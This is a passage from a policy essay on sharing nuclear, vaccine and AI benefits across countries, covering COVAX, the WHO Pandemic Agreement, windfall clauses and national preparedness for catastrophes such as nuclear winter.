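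The IAEA's technical cooperation fund has an annual target of a little under €100 million. About 150 countries receive help, so the average is well under €1 million each. The money pays for training, laboratory equipment and advice, and some of the results have been excellent. In the 1990s, for example, the IAEA and its partners helped Tanzania rid Zanzibar's main island of the tsetse fly, which spreads a disease that kills cattle. Aircraft released more than eight million male flies sterilised by radiation, and wild females that mated with them had no offspring.

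Other benefits never reached most of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons. When the IAEA launched a cancer programme in 2022, more than 20 African countries had no radiotherapy. Koeberg in South Africa is still the continent's only operating nuclear power station. Most members couldn't afford reactors, and the treaty didn't oblige anyone to pay for them.

Civilian help has also contributed to weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. It has never joined the NPT, so its test was not a failure of Article IV. Iraq was a party to the treaty, but it ran a secret weapons programme near the declared sites that the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf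 War.

Researchers disagree about how often civilian nuclear aid leads to weapons programmes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann reported in 2009 that countries receiving such aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that the link is weaker than most people think, partly because a civilian programme brings inspectors and makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor.

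In a 2014 paper on the IAEA's technical cooperation, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing reactor fuel, was associated with a greater likelihood of a weapons programme. This makes sense because enrichment plants can produce bomb material, unlike projects such as breeding sterile flies for pest control. The NPT doesn't specify which technologies to share freely, and its members have argued about enrichment for decades.

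### Four ways to share AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Training people is also a way to share resources, but it needs separate treatment because it requires far fewer permissions than sharing compute. The costs in the table are rough examples, not estimates from the paper.

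| Proposal | Who must agree | Example of the cost | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared compute | Chip suppliers, their governments and the host | $40 million for 1,000 chips at $40,000 each, plus electricity and staff | Surveillance, military work, resale of computing time |
| Access to models | The developer and its government | $24 million a year for 100,000 health workers at $20 a month | Fraud, cyberattacks, help with weapons |
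| Training | The trainers and the trainees' employers | $50 million for 1,000 specialists at $50,000 each | Few direct dangers, though skilled people may build harmful systems |
| A share of exceptional profits | The company's board, and in practice its investors | Nothing until profits are very large | Corruption, or spending on weapons |

A cluster of 1,000 chips would be very useful for adapting open models to local languages or forecasting harvests, but far too small to train a frontier model. Someone could use it to remove the safeguards from an open model, but that takes so little compute that refusing to supply the cluster would hardly prevent it. The operator could still check who its customers are and look into unusually large jobs.

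Shared compute also goes out of date. If a frontier cluster has 100,000 similar chips today, the shared one has 1% of its power. If the frontier then quadruples every year, the shared cluster will have less than 0.02% after three years. At the July briefing, Bengio said that other countries will catch up fairly quickly if AI progress levels off soon, but that the gap will probably widen if progress continues at the current rate. A single gift of equipment is worth much less in the second case, so an agreement should fix a share of current frontier capacity and renew it regularly.

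A country that uses a model over the internet gets improvements as they come, and the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a criminal. But the developer or its government can also cut off the entire country, as the American restrictions of 2026 showed. A contract could require six months' notice before access is cut off, except where there is specific evidence of a serious attack, and could let the country keep an open model as a backup.

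Training needs fewer permissions than any other form of sharing, and all the others depend on it. But a company abroad may offer a newly trained specialist ten times her salary, so funding permanent posts at home is as important as funding courses.

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. They measure "extraordinary" against the output of the whole world economy. Suppose that output is $100 trillion a year, and a company owes nothing on its first $100 billion of profit, 1% on profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% on profit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion:

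- With a profit of $130 billion, it owes 1% of $30 billion, or $300 million.
- With a profit of $2 trillion, it owes $9 billion on the middle band and $200 billion on the top one, or $209 billion.

A board might sign because the company will probably never earn $2 trillion a year, so the promise costs little and may win goodwill. But if the company does earn that much, it could save billions of dollars by escaping the promise, and it may be powerful enough to do so. For instance, it could move profits to a subsidiary or ask a friendly government to change the law.

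OpenAI's history gives some grounds for this worry. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised any returns above that to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the cap in a restructuring, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. Those shares could turn out to be worth more than the old promise, but the company changed the terms long before any investor had reached the cap. A clause meant to benefit other countries would need someone outside the company with a legal right to enforce it.

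Even an enforceable windfall clause would do little for protection, because it would provide money only after AI had become enormously profitable. A country that wants to repair its hospitals' software before then needs other funding.

### How many lives fairer vaccine distribution would have saved

COVID-19 is the best test of whether countries share protection during a catastrophe. Companies had effective vaccines within a year, but by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

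Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London (2022) fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries during the first year of vaccination, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines saved about 14.4 million lives based on officially reported deaths, or 19.8 million based on all deaths above the normal level, which include people who died without being tested. They also calculated what would have happened if countries that missed the international coverage targets had met them.

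Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick (2022) modelled the redistribution of available vaccine doses among 152 countries according to population, with older people vaccinated first in every country.

| Study | What changes | Additional deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Every country vaccinates at least 20% of its people | 156,900 |
| Watson and colleagues | Every country vaccinates at least 40% | 599,300 |
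| Moore and colleagues | Countries share all doses by population | About 1.3 million |
| Moore and colleagues | The same, and rich countries keep restrictions for longer | Up to 3.8 million |

The results differ mainly because the two studies modelled different changes. Watson and colleagues added doses where countries fell short, without taking any from other countries. Moore and colleagues moved doses that rich countries had used, so people in those countries would have waited longer. The 3.8 million figure is the combined effect of two policies, and vaccine sharing alone would not have achieved it.

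Even 1.3 million deaths is far fewer than the 19.8 million that vaccines prevented. One reason is that rich countries have many more old people, who were the most likely to die of COVID-19, so vaccinating them saved many lives. A disease that mostly killed children would make the same unequal distribution far more deadly, because poorer countries have younger populations. Both estimates assume that health workers could have given the extra doses in time, which several countries would have found difficult.

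### Why COVAX missed its targets

Gavi, the vaccine alliance, ran the COVAX programme with WHO and the epidemic research coalition CEPI to buy vaccines jointly for all countries. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about 900 million.

Rich governments signed contracts in 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work, while COVAX was still raising money. COVAX then relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports and did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. It was protecting its own people, as European governments had done. In March 2021, Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia, which was rich but made too little vaccine of its own.

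COVAX came to depend on donations, and many donated doses arrived late and close to their expiry date. UNICEF reported that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly for that reason. Nigeria destroyed about a million expired doses the same month.

Countries also had trouble using the doses they received. The Democratic Republic of the Congo received 1.7 million doses in March 2021 and returned about 1.3 million for other countries to use because it could not vaccinate people fast enough. It delayed the start of its campaign over safety concerns, many people distrusted the vaccine, and health workers had to reach remote villages. Health ministries also can't easily hire and train vaccinators when they learn delivery dates only a few weeks ahead.

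### Exchanging pathogen samples for vaccines

Member states adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to try to settle the terms for sharing samples and vaccines before the next emergency. According to The Peninsula, developing countries had feared that they would hand over samples of a new virus and then be unable to get the vaccines companies made from them. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 for the same reason.

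Under the text that WHO (2025) published, the exchange would work like this:

1. A country that finds a dangerous new pathogen quickly shares samples and the genetic sequence.
2. Laboratories and companies use them to develop vaccines, tests and treatments.
3. The head of WHO declares a pandemic emergency under the International Health Regulations.
4. Companies that have signed contracts give WHO rapid access to part of their production as they make it. The target is 20%. They have to donate at least 10%, and reserve the rest at affordable prices, with some flexibility for each company.
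5. WHO distributes the products according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

Only the 10% donation is a firm minimum, although people often describe this as a promise of 20%. If companies made one billion doses of a two-dose vaccine, the minimum donation would be 100 million doses, enough to vaccinate 50 million people, or about 7% of the roughly 700 million people in the world's low-income countries.

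| | 20% target | 10% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Doses for WHO | 200 million | 100 million |
| People who get two doses | 100 million | 50 million |
| Share of 700 million people | 14% | 7% |
| Share if makers of only 60% of the doses sign | 9% | 4% |

Even these figures are generous, because other countries would need the doses too. COVAX served 92 lower-income economies with almost four billion people. Doses for 100 million people would cover less than 3% of them, but that could still be enough for most of their doctors and nurses and some of the people at greatest risk.

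The agreement looks better in a pandemic as large as COVID-19. Companies made roughly 11 billion doses in 2021, so if all of them had signed, WHO's target share would have been 2.2 billion doses and its minimum 1.1 billion. The minimum is not much more than COVAX delivered. But because WHO would have received its share as doses were produced, they would have arrived steadily through the year, and earlier doses save more lives.

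### Why the agreement is not yet in force

The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and it then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. They missed the original deadline of May 2026 and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November after the ninth round of talks. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds are planned for January, February and March 2027.

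The main dispute is over who has to sign a contract, and when. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that developed countries want very fast sharing, in some versions with anonymous users, and have resisted requiring everyone who uses the material to sign an enforceable contract. Developing countries reply that they would be giving up their data with nothing guaranteed in return.

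Anonymity matters because a company can now design a vaccine without a sample of the virus. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from the published genetic sequence within days. If a company can download a sequence without giving its name, WHO can't tell whether that company owes anyone vaccines. But registration takes time, and even a week's delay in an outbreak could kill people, many of them in the countries the rule is meant to help. Automatic registration, with standard terms that a laboratory accepts online in a few minutes, would add very little delay.

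The African Group has proposed a stronger version. According to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*, states or regional hubs would keep control of samples and data, and a manufacturer would need one contract with them for access and another with WHO on sharing benefits. This would give the country that finds a virus more bargaining power, but it could let one government delay vaccine research for everyone.

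The negotiators also have smaller problems. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network.

Technology transfer, which would let more countries make vaccines themselves, caused the last big dispute before the agreement was adopted. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a split between countries that wanted transfer to be strictly voluntary and others that wanted stronger obligations. The final text mostly promotes transfer "as mutually agreed", so a company can refuse.

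The United States left WHO in January 2026 and has stayed out of the agreement. American companies could still sign contracts, but their government could stop the doses from leaving the country.

### Four tests for a sharing agreement

These cases suggest how to judge an agreement before anyone needs it. Suppose several countries want early access to the restricted AI models that find software flaws, so their banks and hospitals are not left behind, as they might have been in 2026.

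**Delivery terms should be agreed before a crisis.** COVAX had to compete for vaccines with governments that already had contracts. A software-scanning agreement should state an amount and a deadline, such as 1,000 hours of scanning for each member within seven days after the developer first gives any other outside organisation access. A promise to help "as appropriate" would allow the developer to serve its largest customers first.

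**No single state controls the trigger.** Under the Pandemic Agreement, the head of WHO declares the emergency, and no government can veto the declaration. For software, early access could start automatically when the developer gives the model to its first partner, leaving nobody to lobby. A fair trigger is not enough if one government can still block delivery, as India did in 2021. If each of five producing countries had an independent 30% chance of banning exports, the chance of losing every supplier would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, compared with 30% for a single supplier. In a real crisis, countries would probably ban exports at the same time, so the protection would be weaker but still worthwhile.

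Recipients need people who can use what is shared. If a model finds ten serious flaws a month in a hospital system and local engineers can repair only four, 72 will remain unrepaired after a year, and a list of them would be extremely valuable to a thief. The agreement should therefore pay for engineers before more scanning, just as a vaccine programme needs vaccinators and refrigerators as well as vaccines.

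**Rules would limit dangerous uses.** Members could scan only systems they own or have permission to test. The model would stay on the developer's servers, which would record each scan. A member caught scanning a neighbour's power grid would lose access. An outside auditor, rather than the developer, should decide whether a member has broken the rules, because the developer may have commercial reasons to cut off a customer.

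The Pandemic Agreement does fairly well on the trigger and on delivery, if countries finish the annex. It is weaker on local capacity, because many of its commitments on health workers and production depend on available resources. Article IV of the NPT did badly on delivery, and its limits became effective only gradually, as inspectors gained wider powers after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered.

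### Whether limits protect a monopoly

The countries that set limits on dangerous uses usually already have the technology. In 1998, after India's second series of nuclear tests, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the NPT system "nuclear apartheid" because it let five countries keep weapons that it denied to the rest. Many developing countries complain that nuclear suppliers use safety as an excuse to withhold civilian technology. A company that sells AI has an even more obvious motive to cite safety, since a rule against sharing its model also keeps out competitors.

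This objection is often right about motives, but it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary. Without them, a hacking tool would reach criminals as soon as it reached a Kenyan bank. States that don't control the technology are often the least able to cope with its misuse, so they have their own reasons to want limits. They are entitled to ask that the limits go no further than the danger requires, and that those who do control the technology obey them too. If an AI company may not sell an unrestricted model to the Kenyan police because they might use it to monitor journalists, it shouldn't sell the same model to the American police without equivalent safeguards.

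A limit should also end when it stops preventing harm. Once anyone can download an open model that finds software flaws as well as the restricted model does, refusing access to the restricted model protects only the developer's business. An agreement could require an independent body, such as the shared testing centre, to compare restricted models with open ones every six months and lift restrictions that no longer prevent harm.

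When a technology is too dangerous to share, those who have it can still offer the service it provides. In 2017 the IAEA opened a bank in Kazakhstan that holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fuel a large power reactor. A country that accepts inspections can buy from the bank if a political dispute cuts off its fuel, so it has less reason to build its own enrichment plant. Several developing countries were suspicious, and supported the bank only on the understanding that they would keep their right to enrich. The equivalent for AI would be to guarantee governments the use of a capable model, run on servers in at least two countries, if they agree to monitoring. They would not receive the model's weights.

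## Preparing for a catastrophe that is not prevented

Governments that can't prevent a nuclear war or an AI disaster can still decide how much food and fuel to store, what their farmers would grow in a cold year, which essential services to connect to foreign servers, and whether to practise running those services without those servers. They can do all this without a great power's permission and without knowing which catastrophe is coming.

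Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on how well different places would withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, cyberattacks, solar storms, pandemics, and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which can disable electronics over a wide area. They concluded that most countries invest little or nothing in preparing for catastrophes on this scale, and that no place on Earth would be resilient to all of them. The table adapts and extends their list of measures, in roughly the order a government could take them.

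| Measure | Threats it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| List critical imports and digital services | All | A list changes nothing by itself |
| Keep minimum stocks of food, fuel and medicine | All | Most stocks run out within months |
| Plan rationing | All | Rationing divides a shortage but doesn't end it |
| Prepare foods that need less sunlight | Nuclear winter, eruptions, asteroids | Production takes months to build up |
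| Keep manual controls and local power | Cyberattacks, AI failures, solar storms, electromagnetic pulse | They help little if harvests fail |
| Agree with neighbours to keep trade open | All, though a pandemic may close borders | Governments may break their word |
| Rehearse | All | Lessons cost money to act on |

### Finding what the country cannot do without

For each critical import or service, a government needs to know how long the country could manage without it and how long a replacement would take. If the country has 20 days of diesel and a new supplier would take 60 to deliver, it faces 40 days without fuel for harvesting, pumping water and delivering food.

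Some imports are easy to overlook because their loss does no harm for months. In 2026, the war between the United States, Israel and Iran almost stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the raw material in nitrogen fertiliser. A country with full grain stores might not have noticed until its next harvest was poor. Gulf News' *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a UN warning that fertiliser shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity.

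Digital services can depend on a single cable. In January 2022, an undersea eruption cut Tonga's international and domestic communication cables, and restoring the international one took about five weeks.

### What the island rankings leave out

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two public health researchers in New Zealand, have compared whole countries in this way. To demonstrate their method, they ranked 20 island states on nine aspects of resilience in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020). Evidence from COVID-19 later gave some support to the idea that islands could serve as refuges. Jehn and colleagues cite research that found about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands, compared with 194 elsewhere.

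Boyd and Wilson assessed 38 island nations for a catastrophe that blocks sunlight. The Independent reports that New Zealand, Australia, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands did best. Boyd and Wilson's case study of New Zealand found that it could probably feed its people, but that it made too few essential components and depended heavily on imported refined fuel, which it needs to run its tractors. Its only oil refinery closed in 2022. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow much more food than they need, but they lack the industry to sustain a modern economy without trade.

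Even New Zealand might not have enough food after a nuclear war. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production* found that the country's current production of frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone. To make up the shortfall, New Zealand would need to grow more of these crops, use greenhouses or keep enough livestock on hardy grasses.

The rankings are also meant to find places where humanity could survive and rebuild. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Boyd and Wilson want governments to discuss these refuges at international summits. Such refuges make sense for preventing extinction, but a fund that followed the rankings would spend its money in Australia and New Zealand, which are already rich, and none in landlocked Malawi. Jehn and colleagues add that these two countries come up so often partly because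 a small group of researchers has studied them closely.

### Stocks and rationing

A few months of stored food would give a country time to change what it grows and find new suppliers. At 1,911 kilocalories a day, the minimum in the 2022 famine study, a person needs about 205 kg of grain a year. At $300 a tonne, a three-month supply for a country of 10 million people would cost about $154 million and a five-year supply about $3.1 billion, before paying for storage. García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues consider relying on stockpiles alone far too expensive, because a loss of sunlight could disrupt farming for five to ten years.

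Grain stocks don't help much if they are far from the people who need them. By American estimates, China holds roughly half of the world's stored wheat but has only about a sixth of the world's people. The same problem can arise within a country if the government stores its grain near the capital and the hungriest people live several days' drive away.

A government also has to decide in advance how to ration food and fuel. Even if there is enough food for everyone, leaving its distribution to prices would let richer households eat normally while the poorest went short. Fuel should probably go first to water pumps, hospitals and farm machinery. The rationing system should also be able to run on paper, since a ration card on a mobile phone would be useless after an attack on the phone network.

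### Growing food with less sunlight

*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade* (2024) modelled a nuclear winter caused by 150 million tonnes of soot, the largest scenario in the famine research. Without trade or any adaptation, the model predicted a global famine. The paper also tested rationing, storing food for the coldest years, and quickly expanding production of foods that depend less on today's climate.

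The simplest adaptation is to move crops. Farmers in the tropics could plant potatoes, barley or wheat varieties from cooler countries, but they would need the seed. If each tonne of seed produced ten tonnes of new seed per season, 1,000 tonnes would become 100,000 tonnes after two seasons. At 150 kg per hectare, that would plant about 670,000 hectares. A country that already had 10,000 tonnes would have that much a season earlier. Jehn and colleagues suggest that Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand could fare better by working with northern countries to move crops. Northern governments could offer seed in return for a share of the harvest, preferably under an agreement made before the war.

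*Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024) found that farms in tropical seas could supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's demand for human food within about 9 to 14 months. That figure includes animal feed and biofuel, because many seaweeds are high in iodine and people can't safely eat large amounts of them. Seaweed would grow faster after a larger war, because the ocean would mix more and bring up nutrients. The main limit is how fast people could build the farms. *Seaweed Cultivation* (Hinge, Grilo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost at $400–450 per dry tonne, which is above current prices but less than half the peak price of rice in 2008.

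Factories could also make food without sunlight. Some bacteria feed on methane, the main component of natural gas, and people or animals could eat the protein they produce. A plant in Chongqing, China, can make about 20,000 tonnes of feed this way each year. If 70% of that is protein and a person needs 50 grams a day, the plant could meet the protein needs of about 770,000 people. The world would need more than 10,000 such plants, so this is a better option for a gas producer such as Algeria than for a country with neither gas nor a chemical industry.

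*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that people could probably avoid life-threatening deficiencies on a mix of such foods, though they might lack some vitamins or minerals. This depends on an effective response and a rapid increase in production. Much of the research comes from people connected with one charity, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes these foods. Nobody has tested the foods at anything like this scale. Trial farms and factories would show whether the estimates are realistic.

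### Manual and local substitutes

Ukraine returned its electricity grid to manual control after Russian cyberattacks disrupted the digital systems. According to Jehn and colleagues, older grids are more likely to allow this. A country that modernises its grid could keep some manual switches and the staff who know how to use them. It could also divide the grid into sections that can run separately, and set up shortwave radio for when the phones fail.

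A hospital that uses a foreign AI model to assess patients needs nurses who still regularly do assessments themselves. Kenya could prepare for a mobile money failure by keeping extra banknotes in each county and requiring large shops to have a way to record sales offline.

Poorer countries have an advantage in some of these cases, because farms that use little fertiliser or pesticide would lose less of their output if industry stopped. But such farms usually produce less to begin with, and switching to this kind of farming suddenly causes hardship. When Soviet supplies ended in the early 1990s, Cuba replaced many tractors with oxen and grew vegetables in its cities. It avoided mass starvation, but adults lost about 5 kg on average.

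### Export bans and the rice crisis of 2007–08

Even the best-prepared countries would probably need imports. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) gives top priority to keeping trade open and using crops as food before feed or biofuel. After the Tambora eruption of 1815 ruined European harvests, grain from Russia helped prevent famine. In a crisis, however, exporters have a strong reason to keep their food at home.

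In the autumn of 2007, rice cost about $330 a tonne. That October, India began restricting exports because it was worried about food prices at home, and Vietnam and others did the same. Importers hurried to buy what was left, and by spring 2008 the price had reached about $1,000. The world had just had a record rice harvest, but only about 7% of its rice was traded internationally, so restrictions by a few exporters had a large effect. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated in 2012 that about 45% of the price rise between 2006 and 2008 came from governments trying to protect their own consumers by limiting exports and cutting import taxes.

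Rice prices began to fall in May 2008, partly because of news that Japan might sell some of the 1.5 million tonnes of imported rice it had in storage. Japan shipped almost none of it. A large stock can therefore calm a market just by being available, but importers had already paid very high prices for months while Japan's rice sat in warehouses.

Neighbouring countries could agree in advance not to cut the share of their harvests that they export. If a country normally exports 30% of its grain and the harvest falls from 10 million tonnes to 8 million, it would still export 2.4 million. This is more realistic than promising a fixed amount, since the exporter's own people would also have less food. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 had a similar rule for Canadian energy exports to the United States. Many Canadians saw it as a loss of sovereignty, and the treaty that replaced it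 in 2020 dropped the rule. A food pledge might last longer if every member could benefit from it, for instance because one exports grain and another fuel.

A shared reserve would give members food if an exporter broke the pledge, but it has to be big enough. Southeast Asian countries, China, Japan and South Korea have set aside 787,000 tonnes of rice for emergencies, which is only about one day's consumption for the whole group.

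### Rehearsals, and plans without money

A rehearsal can reveal problems that nobody noticed in the written plan. A government could switch off digital payments in one district for a morning, or ask officials to distribute a week's fuel without using the internet. But the rehearsal is wasted if nobody pays to fix the problems it reveals. In October 2016, Britain spent three days rehearsing its response to a flu pandemic and drew 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, several months into COVID-19, the government had fully acted on eight of them.

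A better plan would give each measure a budget, a responsible official and a date for the next test. Poor countries may not be able to count on foreign money to fill gaps in these budgets. According to ICVA's *IRC publishes "New World Disorder"* (2026), the International Rescue Committee warned in June 2026 that humanitarian funding was weakening just as a food catastrophe threatened 363 million people.

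### The emergency platform that governments did not create

In 2021, Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform to coordinate the response to "complex global shocks", sudden crises that harm much of the world in several ways at once. It was to be a set of procedures, with no permanent staff. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, describes how it would work:

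1. UN officials assess how severe, widespread and complex the shock is, and whether existing bodies can cope.
2. The Secretary-General consults the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the relevant governments and regional organisations, and international agencies and lenders.
3. The Secretary-General decides whether to activate the platform.
4. Experts, governments, lenders, companies and charities coordinate help and make public commitments.

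The platform could have responded to a pandemic, a collapse in food trade or a failure of digital networks. It had no numerical threshold and no new money.

Most governments liked the idea, but some in the Global South insisted that it respect the UN Charter's ban on interfering in countries' internal affairs. They presumably feared that a declared emergency would give outsiders an excuse to act on their territory without permission. Some also suspected that the companies and charities involved would mostly have ties to the Global North, and that a crisis would only count as global once it hurt rich countries. Critics also wanted any emergency to have a clear end date, so that it could not become permanent.

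Negotiators weakened the proposal for emergency platforms as they drafted the 2024 Pact for the Future. In May, the draft asked the Secretary-General to "convene and operationalize" the platforms. In July, they added national consent and protected the Security Council's role. In August, they specified that an armed conflict was not by itself a complex global shock. The adopted text doesn't mention platforms, so nobody can activate one under the Pact. Instead, the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* asks the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, within existing powers and in consultation with member states.

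The UN set up an internal task team and completed a short paper on definitions and existing arrangements in 2025. It planned to consult governments late that year. According to IISD, a research institute, governments met in July 2026 to discuss progress on the whole Pact, which they will review in 2028.

The dispute over Hormuz suggests that the platform would have threatened sovereignty less than its critics feared, but also achieved less than its supporters hoped. Guterres created a task force on fertiliser shipments in March 2026 without one. Massoud (2026) reports in *UN chief launches task force to safeguard Hormuz humanitarian flows* that the task force promised to fully respect national sovereignty and that Iran agreed to help humanitarian shipments pass. The task force had a plan by August, but Guterres said that "sovereign decisions remain entirely with participating member states"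 (Arab News, *Guterres urges states to engage with UN task force on maritime trade*). In November, the UN was still urging the United States and Iran to let fertiliser through.

A platform might have brought the right people together faster, but it couldn't have made either country cooperate. The UN has had more success when the warring parties wanted a deal. In 2022, it and Turkey brokered an agreement that let Ukraine export almost 33 million tonnes of grain and other food through the Black Sea before Russia withdrew in 2023.

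### Whether preparation lets others off

Hoffman reports the criticism that managing the consequences of shocks may reduce political pressure to remove their causes. For nuclear war, whether preparation weakens prevention depends on who is preparing. If a nuclear-armed state builds shelters and food stores for its own people, its leaders may become more willing to risk a war, or a rival may think they have. In the 1970s, some American analysts took Soviet civil defence as a sign that Moscow thought it could fight a nuclear war and win. Grain stores in Kenya are unlikely to have this effect, because there is little sign that fear of a famine there restrains Russia or the United States now.

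The objection that preparation moves the burden onto the victims is harder to answer. If the three-month grain store costs $15 million a year to maintain, a country of 10 million people has to pay that partly because other countries keep missiles on alert. It would still do better to build the store and ask others to pay part of the cost than to refuse in protest, because its own people would go hungry if a catastrophe came.

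Some developing countries told the UN that whoever causes a global shock should pay to manage it. Money for a grain store would have to come every year, before any shock. Recipients should also state that accepting the money doesn't mean they consent to the danger or give up the right to later claims. The Marshall Islands gave up that right in 1986.

States with nuclear weapons or advanced AI could fairly object to paying the whole bill, because the grain store would also help after a volcanic eruption, which nobody causes. Governments might agree to attribute half of the $15 million annual cost to nuclear war and AI, and raise that half through fees on warheads on high alert and very large AI training runs. Countries would pay the other half according to income. If a state took its missiles off alert and so paid less, the income-based payments would have to rise, because the total cost would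 stay the same.
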